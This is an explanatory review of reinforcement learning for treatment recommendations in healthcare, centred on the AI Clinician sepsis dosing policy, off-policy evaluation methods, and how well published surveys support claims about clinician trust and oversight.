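# Reinforcement learning in healthcare: what the surveys say about clinician trust, oversight and clinical use

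## How reinforcement learning produces a treatment recommendation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of actions how to choose actions that maximise total reward over time. It suits problems where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made, as often happens in medicine. A doctor in intensive care, for example, sets a drug dose, watches the patient for a few hours and adjusts it, and the most important outcome, whether the patient lives, may not be clear for weeks. Researchers have applied RL to healthcare mainly by deriving treatment recommendations from old patient records. Very little of this work has changed patients' care, and Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds most reported progress still "far from routine intervention". Knowing how an algorithm uses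 records to recommend a dose makes it easier to understand why, and under what conditions clinicians might trust such advice or hospitals keep control of it.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, as a demonstration that RL could extract a treatment strategy from routine hospital data. This section describes its set-up in some detail because much of the later research on sepsis copies it.

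### Sepsis and the dispute over doses

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guidelines, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer get enough blood and oxygen. While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors have two main ways to support circulation. Intravenous fluids, usually a salt solution, add volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

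Both can do harm. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and early vasopressors expose some patients to a powerful drug when fluid alone would soon have corrected their blood pressure. Doctors still disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. The international guideline by Prescott and colleagues suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person), followed by vasopressors if the pressure stays low. It grades the evidence for that volume as low in certainty and the evidence for giving fluid first as very low. A separate European guideline suggests up to 30 millilitres per kilogram. For patients whose circulation is still failing after the first round of fluid, Prescott and colleagues accept either a generous or a sparing approach, because four randomised trials with 3,320 patients found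 no difference in deaths between the two (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) have since published one of the trials that the guideline panel was waiting for. They randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails. Half were assigned to get vasopressors early and little fluid, and the other half to get more fluid and vasopressors later. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first day. Fluid on the lungs was rarer in that group (0.6% against 5.0%), but the median number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90 was 76 in both groups.

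When two treatments do equally well on average, some patients may still do better on one and some on the other. The AI Clinician's designers had this uncertainty in mind. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a later defence of their work, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) wrote that decades of research had failed to settle how much fluid an individual patient needs, which patients need vasopressors, when to start them, and how to balance the two.

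### From patient records to a policy

The training data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The designers used 17,083 admissions with sepsis. They left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the algorithm would have learned from choices that were no longer meant to prolong life. They kept back a fifth of the admissions for checking, which left 13,666 to learn from. They used a second database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 American intensive care units, only for testing. Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London's announcement of the study, quotes a senior author as saying that the system had learnt from 100,000 patients, which is about seven times the true figure.

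For each patient, the designers took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, covering 48 variables such as age, existing illnesses, blood pressure and laboratory results. They divided this record into four-hour steps, averaging repeated measurements such as heart rate within each step and adding up quantities such as urine output. The average record had a little over 14 steps.

In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step, but only the average enters the model. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the interval was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes. Most later studies kept the same interval. When Sun and Tang (2025) compared intervals in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, steps of one and two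 hours gave the best and most stable policies overall, although the pattern varied with the learning setup.

A state is the recorded condition of the patient at one step. With 48 variables, few records are identical, so the designers grouped similar ones using a clustering method called k-means. It treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, places a chosen number of centres, and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats the assignment and the move until the groups stop changing. The designers chose 750 groups. Fewer would have put dissimilar patients in the same group, and more than about a thousand would have left many groups nearly empty. Two further states, death and discharge, end the sequence.

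From this point on, the model assigns the same prospects to any two patients in the same state who get the same treatment, regardless of their earlier history. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of healthcare RL (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), calls this assumption the Markov property, meaning that the future depends on the present state and not on the events before it. This is a simplification for sick people, because a patient whose blood pressure has been falling for twelve hours can be in the same state as one whose blood pressure has been rising.

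An **action** is the choice made at a step. Here it combines a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose, each at one of five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses clinicians gave. The top fluid level starts at about 530 millilitres in four hours. The model does not choose any other treatment for sepsis, such as antibiotics or surgery to remove the source of infection.

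The designers then estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another by counting past transitions. Suppose that clinicians chose one action 200 times in a given state, and that 30 of those patients were in state 41 four hours later. The estimated probability of moving to state 41 is then 30/200, or 0.15. Repeating this for every state and action gives a table of probabilities, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The designers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the algorithm could choose only among treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency.

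The reward is the number that scores the result. It was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and −100 if the patient had died. Every earlier step had a reward of zero. Other designers reward short-term improvement in blood pressure or organ function, which can change what the algorithm learns.

**Values.** The algorithm's aim is to make the total reward from any point onwards as large as possible. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, this total, the discounted return, is

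$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician's designers set it at 0.99, so a reward of 100 that arrives at the fourteenth step from now counts as about 88. Nobody knows beforehand how a given patient will fare, and so the algorithm works with the *expected* return, an average over all the courses the illness might take. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The Q-value of an action is its expected discounted return under such a rule:

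$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a \,\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if a patient in state $s$ gets action $a$ now and every later choice follows policy $\pi$. Without discounting, a Q-value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

**Policy.** The algorithm, policy iteration, begins with a random policy. It works out the Q-value of every action in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest value, recalculates (since better choices later on make earlier states worth more), and carries on until nothing changes. The final rule is

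$$\pi^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $Q^{*}$ stands for the Q-values once they have settled.

An example with invented figures shows how this differs from choosing the best immediate result. From one patient state, a large dose of fluid leads with probability 0.6 to a state worth 70 and with probability 0.4 to a state worth 20. A small dose with a vasopressor leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 60 and otherwise to one worth 10. The large dose offers the better chance of the best outcome four hours from now. However, its Q-value is 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) = 49.5, compared with 0.99 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10) = 54.5 for the small dose with a vasopressor, so the policy picks the latter. Komorowski and colleagues describe the same trade-off on the ward, where doctors often give more fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, but the extra fluid harms the organs later.

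The finished policy is a look-up table with 750 rows, each containing one pair of doses. To get a recommendation for a new patient, the software finds the cluster centre nearest to the patient's current data and reads the doses from that cluster's row. The designers built 500 tables from different clusterings and kept the one that scored best on a cautious estimate of its value. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. Patients in the test database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. The designers estimated that the policy would also have outperformed the clinicians, but other researchers dispute how reliable that estimate is.

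### Why a recommendation is harder to check than a prediction

Most machine learning in hospitals predicts outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning recommends treatments. Perera and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking "what will happen" and "what should be done". An early-warning model, for example, might give a patient a 30% risk of death. One patient's outcome cannot show whether that figure is right, but a hospital can count the deaths among all patients given a 30% risk. If about 30 in every 100 died, the model is well calibrated at that risk level.

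Patient records cannot show directly whether a treatment recommendation was right, because they contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Suppose the AI Clinician's policy recommended a vasopressor, but the patient received a litre of fluid and died. To judge the recommendation, one would have to know what would have happened to the same patient on the vasopressor, starting from the same hour. A good outcome does not prove the policy right even when the clinician's treatment matched its recommendation, since the patient might have recovered on the other treatment too.

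Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested the AI Clinician's recommendations with intensive care staff. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, they distinguish two kinds of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, by whether the right answer is known. Diagnostic tools have a known answer, or at least one experts can agree on, so designers can tune the tool against it. For treatments, the best decision is often unknown and experts disagree, as they do over fluids in sepsis. They add that treatment decisions come in sequence, so each dose is partly a response to the effect of the one before. With 25 options at each of 14 steps, there are more than 10<sup>19</sup> possible courses of treatment, and each patient in the records followed only one.

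### Learning without experimenting on patients

Textbook RL gets around this problem by trying actions and observing the results. A program learning a board game can lose a million games before it plays well, and it can test a different move by making it. Perera and colleagues describe RL this way, as learning by trial and error through continuous interaction with an environment. That description is correct for RL in general but misleading about how most healthcare policies are produced. The AI Clinician and nearly all its successors used offline RL, which learns a policy from stored records alone, without trying any treatments.

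An algorithm that explores must sometimes choose a treatment that appears worse on the evidence so far, to find out whether it is, and Zhao notes that unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. The algorithm can therefore learn only from what clinicians already did, which is called their *behaviour policy*. Where clinicians nearly always made the same choice, the records hold almost no information about the others. The AI Clinician's designers responded by restricting the actions it could recommend. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, 5% or less had received it. Newer offline algorithms penalise actions with little support in the data or keep the new policy close to the clinicians' own. Zhao objects that even with these algorithms, it is still necessary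 to ask why a clinician chose a treatment and what the clinician knew that the record leaves out.

Reinforcement learning in healthcare is usually done offline, but there are exceptions. When the action is a message on a phone, a wrong choice does little harm, and researchers can vary the messages at random. HeartSteps, a line of studies on prompts to be physically active, did this in micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person again every time a prompt might be due.

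### What the systems decide, and how far they may act

Zhao sorts healthcare RL into three families according to what the policy decides. Clinical treatment is the most visible. It includes sepsis, mechanical ventilator settings, sedation, anaesthesia, radiotherapy and blood sugar control. Mistakes can injure patients directly, outcomes are serious and often appear late, and the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that are only partly recorded.

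Patient engagement covers reminders, coaching and suggestions from a phone or wearable device, for instance to encourage people to exercise or take their medicines regularly. Feedback comes quickly, but it usually concerns behaviour in the next few hours, and more steps today may not mean better health in five years. People also tire of messages, so a prompt that works in the first week may do nothing by the tenth.

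In health-system operations, the policy allocates scarce resources: appointments, beds, operating rooms, ambulances, or the time of staff who telephone patients. A policy that looks good for each patient it selects can still make everyone else wait longer, so its designers have to consider waiting times and fairness as well as the benefit to those it serves. Language models trained with reinforcement learning, including medical chatbots, are a different use of the method and are not the subject here.

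Across the families, systems also differ in action authority, or how far they may act. Zhao distinguishes systems that generate hypotheses for research, systems that support a clinician who makes the decision, and systems that control a device directly, and argues that a system needs more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. A wrong hypothesis about vasopressors wastes researchers' time, unless someone acts on it without testing it. A wrong recommendation at the bedside goes first to a clinician, who may accept, change, delay or ignore it, so the treatment the patient receives depends on both the software and the staff. When a pump takes its rate directly from the policy, no clinician reviews the rate before it takes effect.

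The 2018 AI Clinician's recommendations were hypotheses. Its designers wanted it to become a decision support tool, and researchers in later studies showed clinicians its recommendations. But when critics called it unsafe, Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had tested it only on past records and that it was "nowhere near ready" to set doses for patients in a closed loop.

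## What the surveys reviewed and where they disagree

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of healthcare RL, most of them since the AI Clinician appeared. Surveys are often the source of general claims about this work, such as the claim that clinicians' lack of trust keeps the systems out of hospitals. The surveys differ in what they looked for and how strictly they selected studies. Their conclusions range from an imminent transformation of medicine to no demonstrated benefit for patients.

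Later reviews built on two early surveys. The broader one, *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) by Yu and colleagues, grouped applications in a way that later reviewers adopted. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), Liu, See and colleagues covered only intensive care. They searched seven databases and found 21 studies, 16 of them about drug doses.

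Otten, Jagesar and colleagues (2024) also kept to intensive care but asked a narrower question, *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* They searched five databases and followed up citations. They fully analysed journal articles that reported outcomes related to patients' health, and used conference papers only in a readiness assessment, which grades how far a technology has moved from idea to routine use. Of the 36 papers they included, 30 described prototypes or models and only six were validation studies.

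Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, wrote for clinicians. They looked for uses of RL in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual, and in dynamic treatment regimes, which are sequences of rules for adjusting treatment as the patient changes. Perera and colleagues covered nearly all of healthcare, from sepsis to robotic surgery and hospital staffing. Zhao wrote a narrative review that started from earlier surveys and guidelines and followed their references to important or typical studies, but did not try to be exhaustive. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), by Gazi and colleagues, is about statistical challenges and methods more than medical evidence, and its references include robot control and recommender systems as well as adaptive clinical trials.

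| Survey | Field | Period covered | Considered and included | Quality of the studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Intensive care | January 2010 to October 2019 | 269 full texts, 21 included | Not assessed |
| Otten and colleagues | Intensive care | Up to 25 March 2022 | 1,033 articles, 36 included | Risk of bias assessed |
| Frommeyer and colleagues | Precision medicine and dynamic treatment | January 2014 to December 2024 | 1,594 articles, 46 included | Overall rating, but no risk-of-bias assessment of each study |
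| Perera and colleagues | All of healthcare | 2020 to 2025 | 350 full texts, 246 included | Not assessed |
| Zhao | All of healthcare | References followed through 2025 | No count | No formal grading |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because some reviewers counted search results and others counted full texts. But Perera and colleagues kept 70% of the full texts they considered, and Liu and colleagues kept 8%. Much of the difference is because Perera and colleagues included papers that applied, evaluated or developed RL in healthcare, using patient data or a simulation. Frommeyer and colleagues were more selective, but one of their criteria was a paper's "impact and relevance", which they do not define. Another team could therefore apply the same criteria and choose different papers from the 46 that they included.

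### What each would count as success

The reviewers agree that nearly all the evidence on treatment comes from old records, and that the algorithms beat the doctors on those records. All 36 papers that Otten and colleagues included reported that RL outperformed clinicians, and all of them relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates from existing records how a new policy would have performed. These results could mean that the algorithms are very good, that the test is easy to pass, or that researchers do not publish the policies that fail it. Zhao complains that failed rollouts and disagreements between estimates tend to stay unpublished.

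Perera and colleagues see these results as the start of a breakthrough. Their subtitle calls RL the "defining leap" in healthcare AI, and they describe its potential as "already validated through several successful demonstrations". Their examples are sedation, taking patients off ventilators, insulin doses and sepsis treatment. Success here means that an algorithm can recommend actions with good long-term results, as estimated from data. They acknowledge that little of this has reached patients, and they blame sparse data, rewards that do not match clinical goals, policies that nobody can explain, and hospital record systems that are hard to connect to. They also list the lack of prospective validation, meaning tests on future patients, as a limitation, which seems to conflict with their claim that RL's potential is already validated.

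Liu and colleagues had set a stricter standard five years earlier. They wrote that the only measure that matters is whether adopting an algorithm improves some clinical outcome. None of the 21 studies they reviewed met this standard, since all used past data or simulated patients, yet the reviewers still saw great potential. They also stated that nobody had evaluated an RL algorithm prospectively. Zhao cites an earlier counterexample, a 2014 paper by Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas on RL control of the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers, though the statement may have been true of intensive care patients.

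Otten and colleagues applied the strict standard and found no study that had demonstrated better outcomes for patients. They found no evidence of benefit outside old records, but this does not mean that RL had been tested on intensive care patients and failed. Their review stops at March 2022, so it cannot settle what later trials have shown.

Zhao, who reviewed the literature to 2025, calls the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Zhao still sees value in a good score on old records, calling it "an early result, not a failed version of a clinical trial". Studies of old records can identify promising treatment patterns and rule out policies with little support in the data before any patient is exposed. But Zhao considers it a mistake to describe a high estimated score as a clinical improvement. Zhao would count a policy as successful only after it had helped in real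 care and continued to help under monitoring, the last two of six levels of evidence.

Zhao also finds that the gap varies by type of application. Treatment studies measure outcomes that matter, such as death, but mostly in one or two intensive care databases. Studies of phone messages more often randomise people, but their outcomes are mostly short-term. Researchers in hospital operations can test a policy in a detailed simulator, but the simulator may leave out how staff would respond to the policy.

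Frommeyer and colleagues make the mistake that Zhao warns of. They write that an algorithm for steroid doses in sepsis "significantly reduced ICU mortality", although they also report that its developers analysed data from 23,106 past admissions. They say another sepsis algorithm achieved a survival rate of 97.81% on MIMIC-III, the Boston database that the AI Clinician learned from, and Perera and colleagues repeat the figure. The database covers admissions up to 2012, and Wu and colleagues published the algorithm in 2023, so none of those patients can have received the treatment it recommended. Frommeyer and colleagues conclude that the use of RL in clinical settings is "rapidly expanding", but their chart shows the number of publications per year rather than clinical use.

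The surveys disagree partly because they differ in scope. Otten and colleagues' verdict of "no demonstrated benefit" covers only intensive care, so it would be wrong to apply it to the whole field. Perera and colleagues' reference list includes at least three trials with patients outside intensive care: one by Jafar and colleagues on insulin in type 1 diabetes, one by Wang and colleagues on type 2 diabetes, and a randomised trial by Aguilera and colleagues of a digital health programme.

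For intensive care, however, Otten and colleagues and Zhao have the better case. Perera and colleagues offer sepsis work as validation, but Otten and colleagues examined the same kind of evidence and judged it to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the developers had evaluated their policies. The surveys also disagree about what research should come next. Perera and colleagues put much of their hope in better methods, including more cautious algorithms and federated learning, which trains one model across several hospitals without moving their records. Zhao wants translational programmes to plan for prospective studies and test policies at more than one site.

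### Gaps and errors in the surveys

Perera and colleagues did not assess the quality of their 246 articles, saying that RL studies have no established reporting standards. Liu and colleagues gave the same reason in 2020, when it was reasonable. (Mengling Feng is the last author on both surveys.) It was a weaker reason by 2025, because Otten and colleagues had since published a review with a risk-of-bias assessment designed for RL in health. Without any grading, the tables list a simulation with ten virtual patients in the same way as a study of 28,000 trial participants.

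Frommeyer and colleagues say they used GRADE, a standard system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. A GRADE rating must consider, among other things, the risk of bias in individual studies, which they acknowledge they did not formally assess.

They also left out IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database, and the preprint server arXiv, to focus on work relevant to clinical practice. Much RL research appears first, or only, at computer science conferences, and half of the 36 papers in Otten and colleagues' review were conference papers. The search also required papers to match "dynamic treatment" or "precision medicine" as well as "reinforcement learning", which narrowed the results further. The AI Clinician was published within the search period, but it is not among the 46 studies or in the reference list.

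When several surveys of intensive care report the same pattern, they are not separate confirmations, because their evidence overlaps. Fifteen of Liu and colleagues' 21 studies used MIMIC-III or its predecessor, both drawn from the same Boston source, and Otten and colleagues' search covers the whole of the earlier period. A peculiarity in those records, such as a local habit in giving fluids, could affect most of the studies and, through them, every survey. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on a single dataset may not hold elsewhere, however large the dataset is.

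By contrast, the two broad surveys of 2025 share few studies, although both teams set out to review much the same research. Only six of the 46 studies that Frommeyer and colleagues reviewed appear in Perera and colleagues' reference list, one of them as an earlier preprint, even though 40 of the 46 fall within the years that Perera and colleagues searched. Neither survey is complete, and readers can infer little when one of them omits a study.

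Most of the reviewers also build RL systems or methods, so they have an interest in how the field is judged. Perera and colleagues describe a framework for treating disease in several organs at once as "successfully implemented", and cite a preprint that shares four of its five authors with the survey. Zhao's survey cites at least six papers that Zhao co-authored, including one on personalised pricing. Several members of Otten and colleagues' team have also developed RL for intensive care, which makes their negative verdict more persuasive.

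Entry 13 in Perera and colleagues' reference list is a paper on choosing treatment for substance use, credited to Baucum, Doe and Smith, with the DOI 10.1145/1234567.1234568. The names "Doe" and "Smith" and the consecutive digits look like placeholders left from a template. A paper with this title may well exist, but the entry does not lead to it. The survey relies on this entry for the largest sample in its tables, about 3.7 million records.

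A single bad entry could be a slip, but there are others:

- Two works on human involvement in machine learning, by different authors and from different years, have the same volume, page numbers and identifier.
- A benchmark called EpiCare appears twice, with different authors each time.
- The table row that cites Aguilera and colleagues' randomised trial gives figures on exercise and blood sugar from 126 trials. One of the few randomised tests of RL in the survey is therefore misreported.
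- Some studies in the tables do not use RL at all. One predicts deaths from sepsis with an ordinary prediction method. Another, by Luther and colleagues, measured how well young people at risk of psychosis learn from rewards. Psychologists call that reinforcement learning as well, but the learners were the patients.

The survey's list has 250 entries, but at least nine works appear twice, so it contains at most 241 different works. That is fewer than the 246 articles the survey is supposed to have included, and some of the 241 are about board games, Tesla's Autopilot or the business history of IBM Watson Health. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list which articles the reviewers selected.

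The other surveys have smaller faults. Zhao's survey and Perera and colleagues' survey both cite *An empirical study of representation learning for reinforcement learning in healthcare* but name different authors, so at least one of them is wrong. Liu and colleagues report excluding 249 of 269 articles and keeping 21, although the subtraction leaves 20. Errors like these do not overturn a conclusion, but they are frequent enough in Perera and colleagues' survey that any result in its tables needs checking against the original study.

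### What the statements about trust rest on

Trust is a clinician's willingness to depend on a system's advice, while reliance is how far that advice changes what the clinician does. To show that lack of trust blocks adoption, one would want evidence that clinicians had a useful RL system available but did not use it because they distrusted it. The surveys cite no such evidence.

Perera and colleagues make the claim most directly. In their introduction, they call the black-box nature of RL models a considerable barrier to clinical use and say that interpretable systems are needed to gain the trust of staff and patients. They cite a 2019 article by Tonekaboni and colleagues, which is relevant but covers what clinicians want from explainable machine learning in general, not whether they use or reject an RL system.

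Their section on explainability and clinical trust has only two references. One is a general survey of explainable RL. The other is a paper on storing web content closer to its users, which they cite for a point about the limits of common explanation methods. In their discussion, they write that black-box policies harm clinicians' trust and regulatory approval, but they cite no source.

They also write that building clinical expertise or oversight into a policy "improves safety and acceptability in practice", and that studies of sepsis treatment and sedation have shown this. They cite only Wu and colleagues' sepsis algorithm, the one with the 97.81% survival figure. Its developers built clinicians' knowledge into the algorithm and tested it on old records. Such a test can show how the policy scores, but not whether ward staff would find it acceptable or catch its mistakes.

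Liu and colleagues suggest that future work make models easier to interpret "so that physicians can have more confidence in accepting the model results", but they give no source. On oversight, they ask who would be liable if a doctor followed a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. They do not say how often either happens. For legal and ethical issues, they refer to a general article on machine learning in healthcare.

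Frommeyer and colleagues say that doctors' limited familiarity with algorithms makes adoption harder and that explainable AI could improve understanding and trust. They cite a general paper on explainable AI in biomedicine. They also say doctors need to be won over and educated, citing a broad overview of AI in healthcare and an opinion article that four of them wrote about medical students. However, they list "How can RL methods gain trust for clinician use?" as an open research question, which describes the current evidence better.

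Zhao has a different worry, that clinicians may accept automated advice too readily (automation bias) or stop paying attention after too many alerts (alert fatigue). Of the surveys, Zhao also comes closest to citing measured behaviour in support. The references include a study by Ancker and colleagues of how workload and repeated alerts affect alert fatigue, and a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of complacency in people who work with automation. Ancker and colleagues studied users of a clinical decision support system, but that system did not use RL to choose treatments. Zhao adds that a plausible explanation produced after a recommendation may not reflect how the model reached it.

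The abstract of Otten and colleagues' review makes no claim about trust at all. Its authors point to the quality of the evaluations.

Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 test of the AI Clinician with intensive care staff provided better evidence, but neither the 2025 survey by Perera and colleagues nor the one by Frommeyer and colleagues cites it.

Several surveys say that lack of trust blocks adoption, but they cite either general writing about explainable AI or no source. Their repetition adds no evidence, so the claim deserves much less weight than its frequency suggests. A simpler explanation is that intensive care units do not use these systems because nobody has shown that the systems help. Hospitals do not adopt drugs that have never been through a trial either, and no one attributes that to doctors' lack of trust. A clinician who declines to follow an untested dosing policy may be judging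 it correctly.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Distrust might make hospitals reluctant to host trials, so that the evidence that would justify trust is never gathered. The surveys offer no data on this, such as how many hospitals turned down a trial and why. If distrust is the main obstacle, developers should work on explanations and staff training. But if the main obstacle is missing evidence, explanations could do harm by making clinicians more willing to follow a bad policy.

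## What old records can show about a treatment policy

The case for the AI Clinician rested on two results from old records. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the treatments it selected had, on average, a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' own choices, and that death rates in the second database were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system would have recommended. Most later sepsis studies offer similar evidence. A clinician who gets advice from such a policy has no trial to consult and has to judge from results like these how much to trust it.

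Trust would be justified if four things were true:

1. The records contain everything important that the treating doctors acted on.
2. Enough similar patients received the treatment that the policy recommends.
3. The method for estimating the policy's value is sound.
4. Future patients and their care will resemble those in the records.

If the assumptions behind an estimate from old records hold, clinicians can reasonably expect the policy to do about as well as estimated. But any of those assumptions can fail, and nobody can confirm from the records alone that they include everything important. Old records can justify testing a policy or abandoning it, but the published sepsis studies do not yet justify a clinician in preferring an untested policy to their own judgement.

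### How off-policy evaluation works

An invented case with a single decision shows how the main methods of off-policy evaluation (OPE) differ. Suppose that 100 patients are in the same state, and doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of them and fluid to the other 80. The new policy would give all 100 the vasopressor. Fifteen of the 20 patients who received it survived. With the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average reward for those 20 patients was 50.

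Direct modelling starts by fitting a model, $\hat Q$, that predicts the return from a patient's state and treatment. The analyst then averages its predictions for the treatments the policy would choose, beginning from each patient's first state:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_1^i)\,\hat Q(s_1^i,a)$$

This gives stable estimates, but they are only as accurate as the model. If few patients received the recommended treatment, the model has to extrapolate from patients who were different or had other treatments.

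Importance sampling does not need a model of outcomes. It gives extra weight to records in which doctors did what the policy would have done, to make up for the records in which they did something else. The weight of record $i$, which has $T_i$ steps, is

$$\rho_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received. The bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it, under their behaviour policy $\pi_b$. If $G_i$ is the total discounted reward in record $i$, the estimate is

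$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i$$

In the example, each vasopressor record has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each fluid record has a weight of zero. The rewards of the 20 vasopressor patients add up to 1,000, so the estimate is 5 × 1,000 / 100 = 50. This method is right on average if the probabilities are right. But Yu and Huang (2023) point out in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that its estimates vary widely when the new policy differs a lot from the doctors' or when treatment has many steps.

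The estimate can even be impossible. Suppose that doctors usually give the vasopressor to 20% of such patients, but by chance 25 of these 100 received it and all 25 survived. Importance sampling then gives 5 × 2,500 / 100 = 125, although a policy that saved everyone would score only 100. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's designers used, avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

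$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_{i}\rho_i}$$

Here it gives 12,500 / 125 = 100. The weighted version varies less but is biased in small samples, and the bias shrinks as the number of records grows. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their confidence intervals might be biased for the same reason.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted difference between what happened and what the model predicted. For a single decision with reward $r$, each patient contributes

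$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\left(r-\hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the model's prediction under the new policy. For a longer course of treatment, the analyst applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the last. Suppose that the model in the example values the vasopressor at 40. The 20 patients who received it did better than that by 10 on average, and each counts five times, so the correction is 5 × 20 × 10 / 100 = 10 and the estimate is 50. If the model had predicted 50 to begin with, the average correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The method therefore gives the right answer in large samples if either the model or the weights are right. If both are wrong, it guarantees nothing.

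All these estimates depend on how many records carry real weight. The effective sample size is a rough measure of this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}$$

If 10,000 patient records have equal weights, the effective sample size is 10,000. If ten of those records have a weight of 1, one has a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0, the effective sample size drops to 400/110, or fewer than four patients.

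The number of records that match a policy falls quickly as treatment gets longer. Suppose doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each of 12 steps, or two days of care in four-hour steps. The chance that a patient's whole course matched the policy is 0.5<sup>12</sup>, or 1 in 4,096, so a database of 10,000 patients contains about two matching records. Each has a weight of 4,096, and the other 9,998 have none. If both patients survived, weighted importance sampling gives the policy a perfect score of 100, ignoring discounting. If one of them died, the score is zero.

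An agreement rate of one half is optimistic when there are 25 possible actions. At a rate of 30% per step, only about one patient in 1.9 million would have received treatment that matched the policy at all 12 steps. Sun and Tang found that shorter steps give better policies, but shorter steps also make full matches rarer, because two days of care contains 48 one-hour steps instead of 12 four-hour ones.

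The effective sample size also depends on which policy the analyst is evaluating, as *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) explains. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the paper. A policy that mostly agrees with the doctors can draw on most of a database, while one that differs sharply from usual practice may have almost no evidence in the same database. A study that reports only its number of admissions therefore omits the most important number, the effective sample size for the policy it evaluates.

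### Whether the records contain what doctors acted on

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. An analyst who cannot see how sick each patient was may conclude that the treatment killed them. This is called confounding by severity. In the following invented case, a vasopressor helps everyone who gets it:

| Patients | Received vasopressor | Deaths | No vasopressor | Deaths |
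|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe cases | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| 500 mild cases | 50 | 4 (8%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 164 (36%) | 550 | 95 (17%) |

Within each severity group, patients on the vasopressor died less often than those not on it. Overall, they died about twice as often, because most of them were severe cases. If the records do not show severity, off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates that withholding the drug from everyone would lower the death rate from 26% under the doctors' treatment decisions to 17%, when it would actually raise it to 30%. A database a hundred times larger would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

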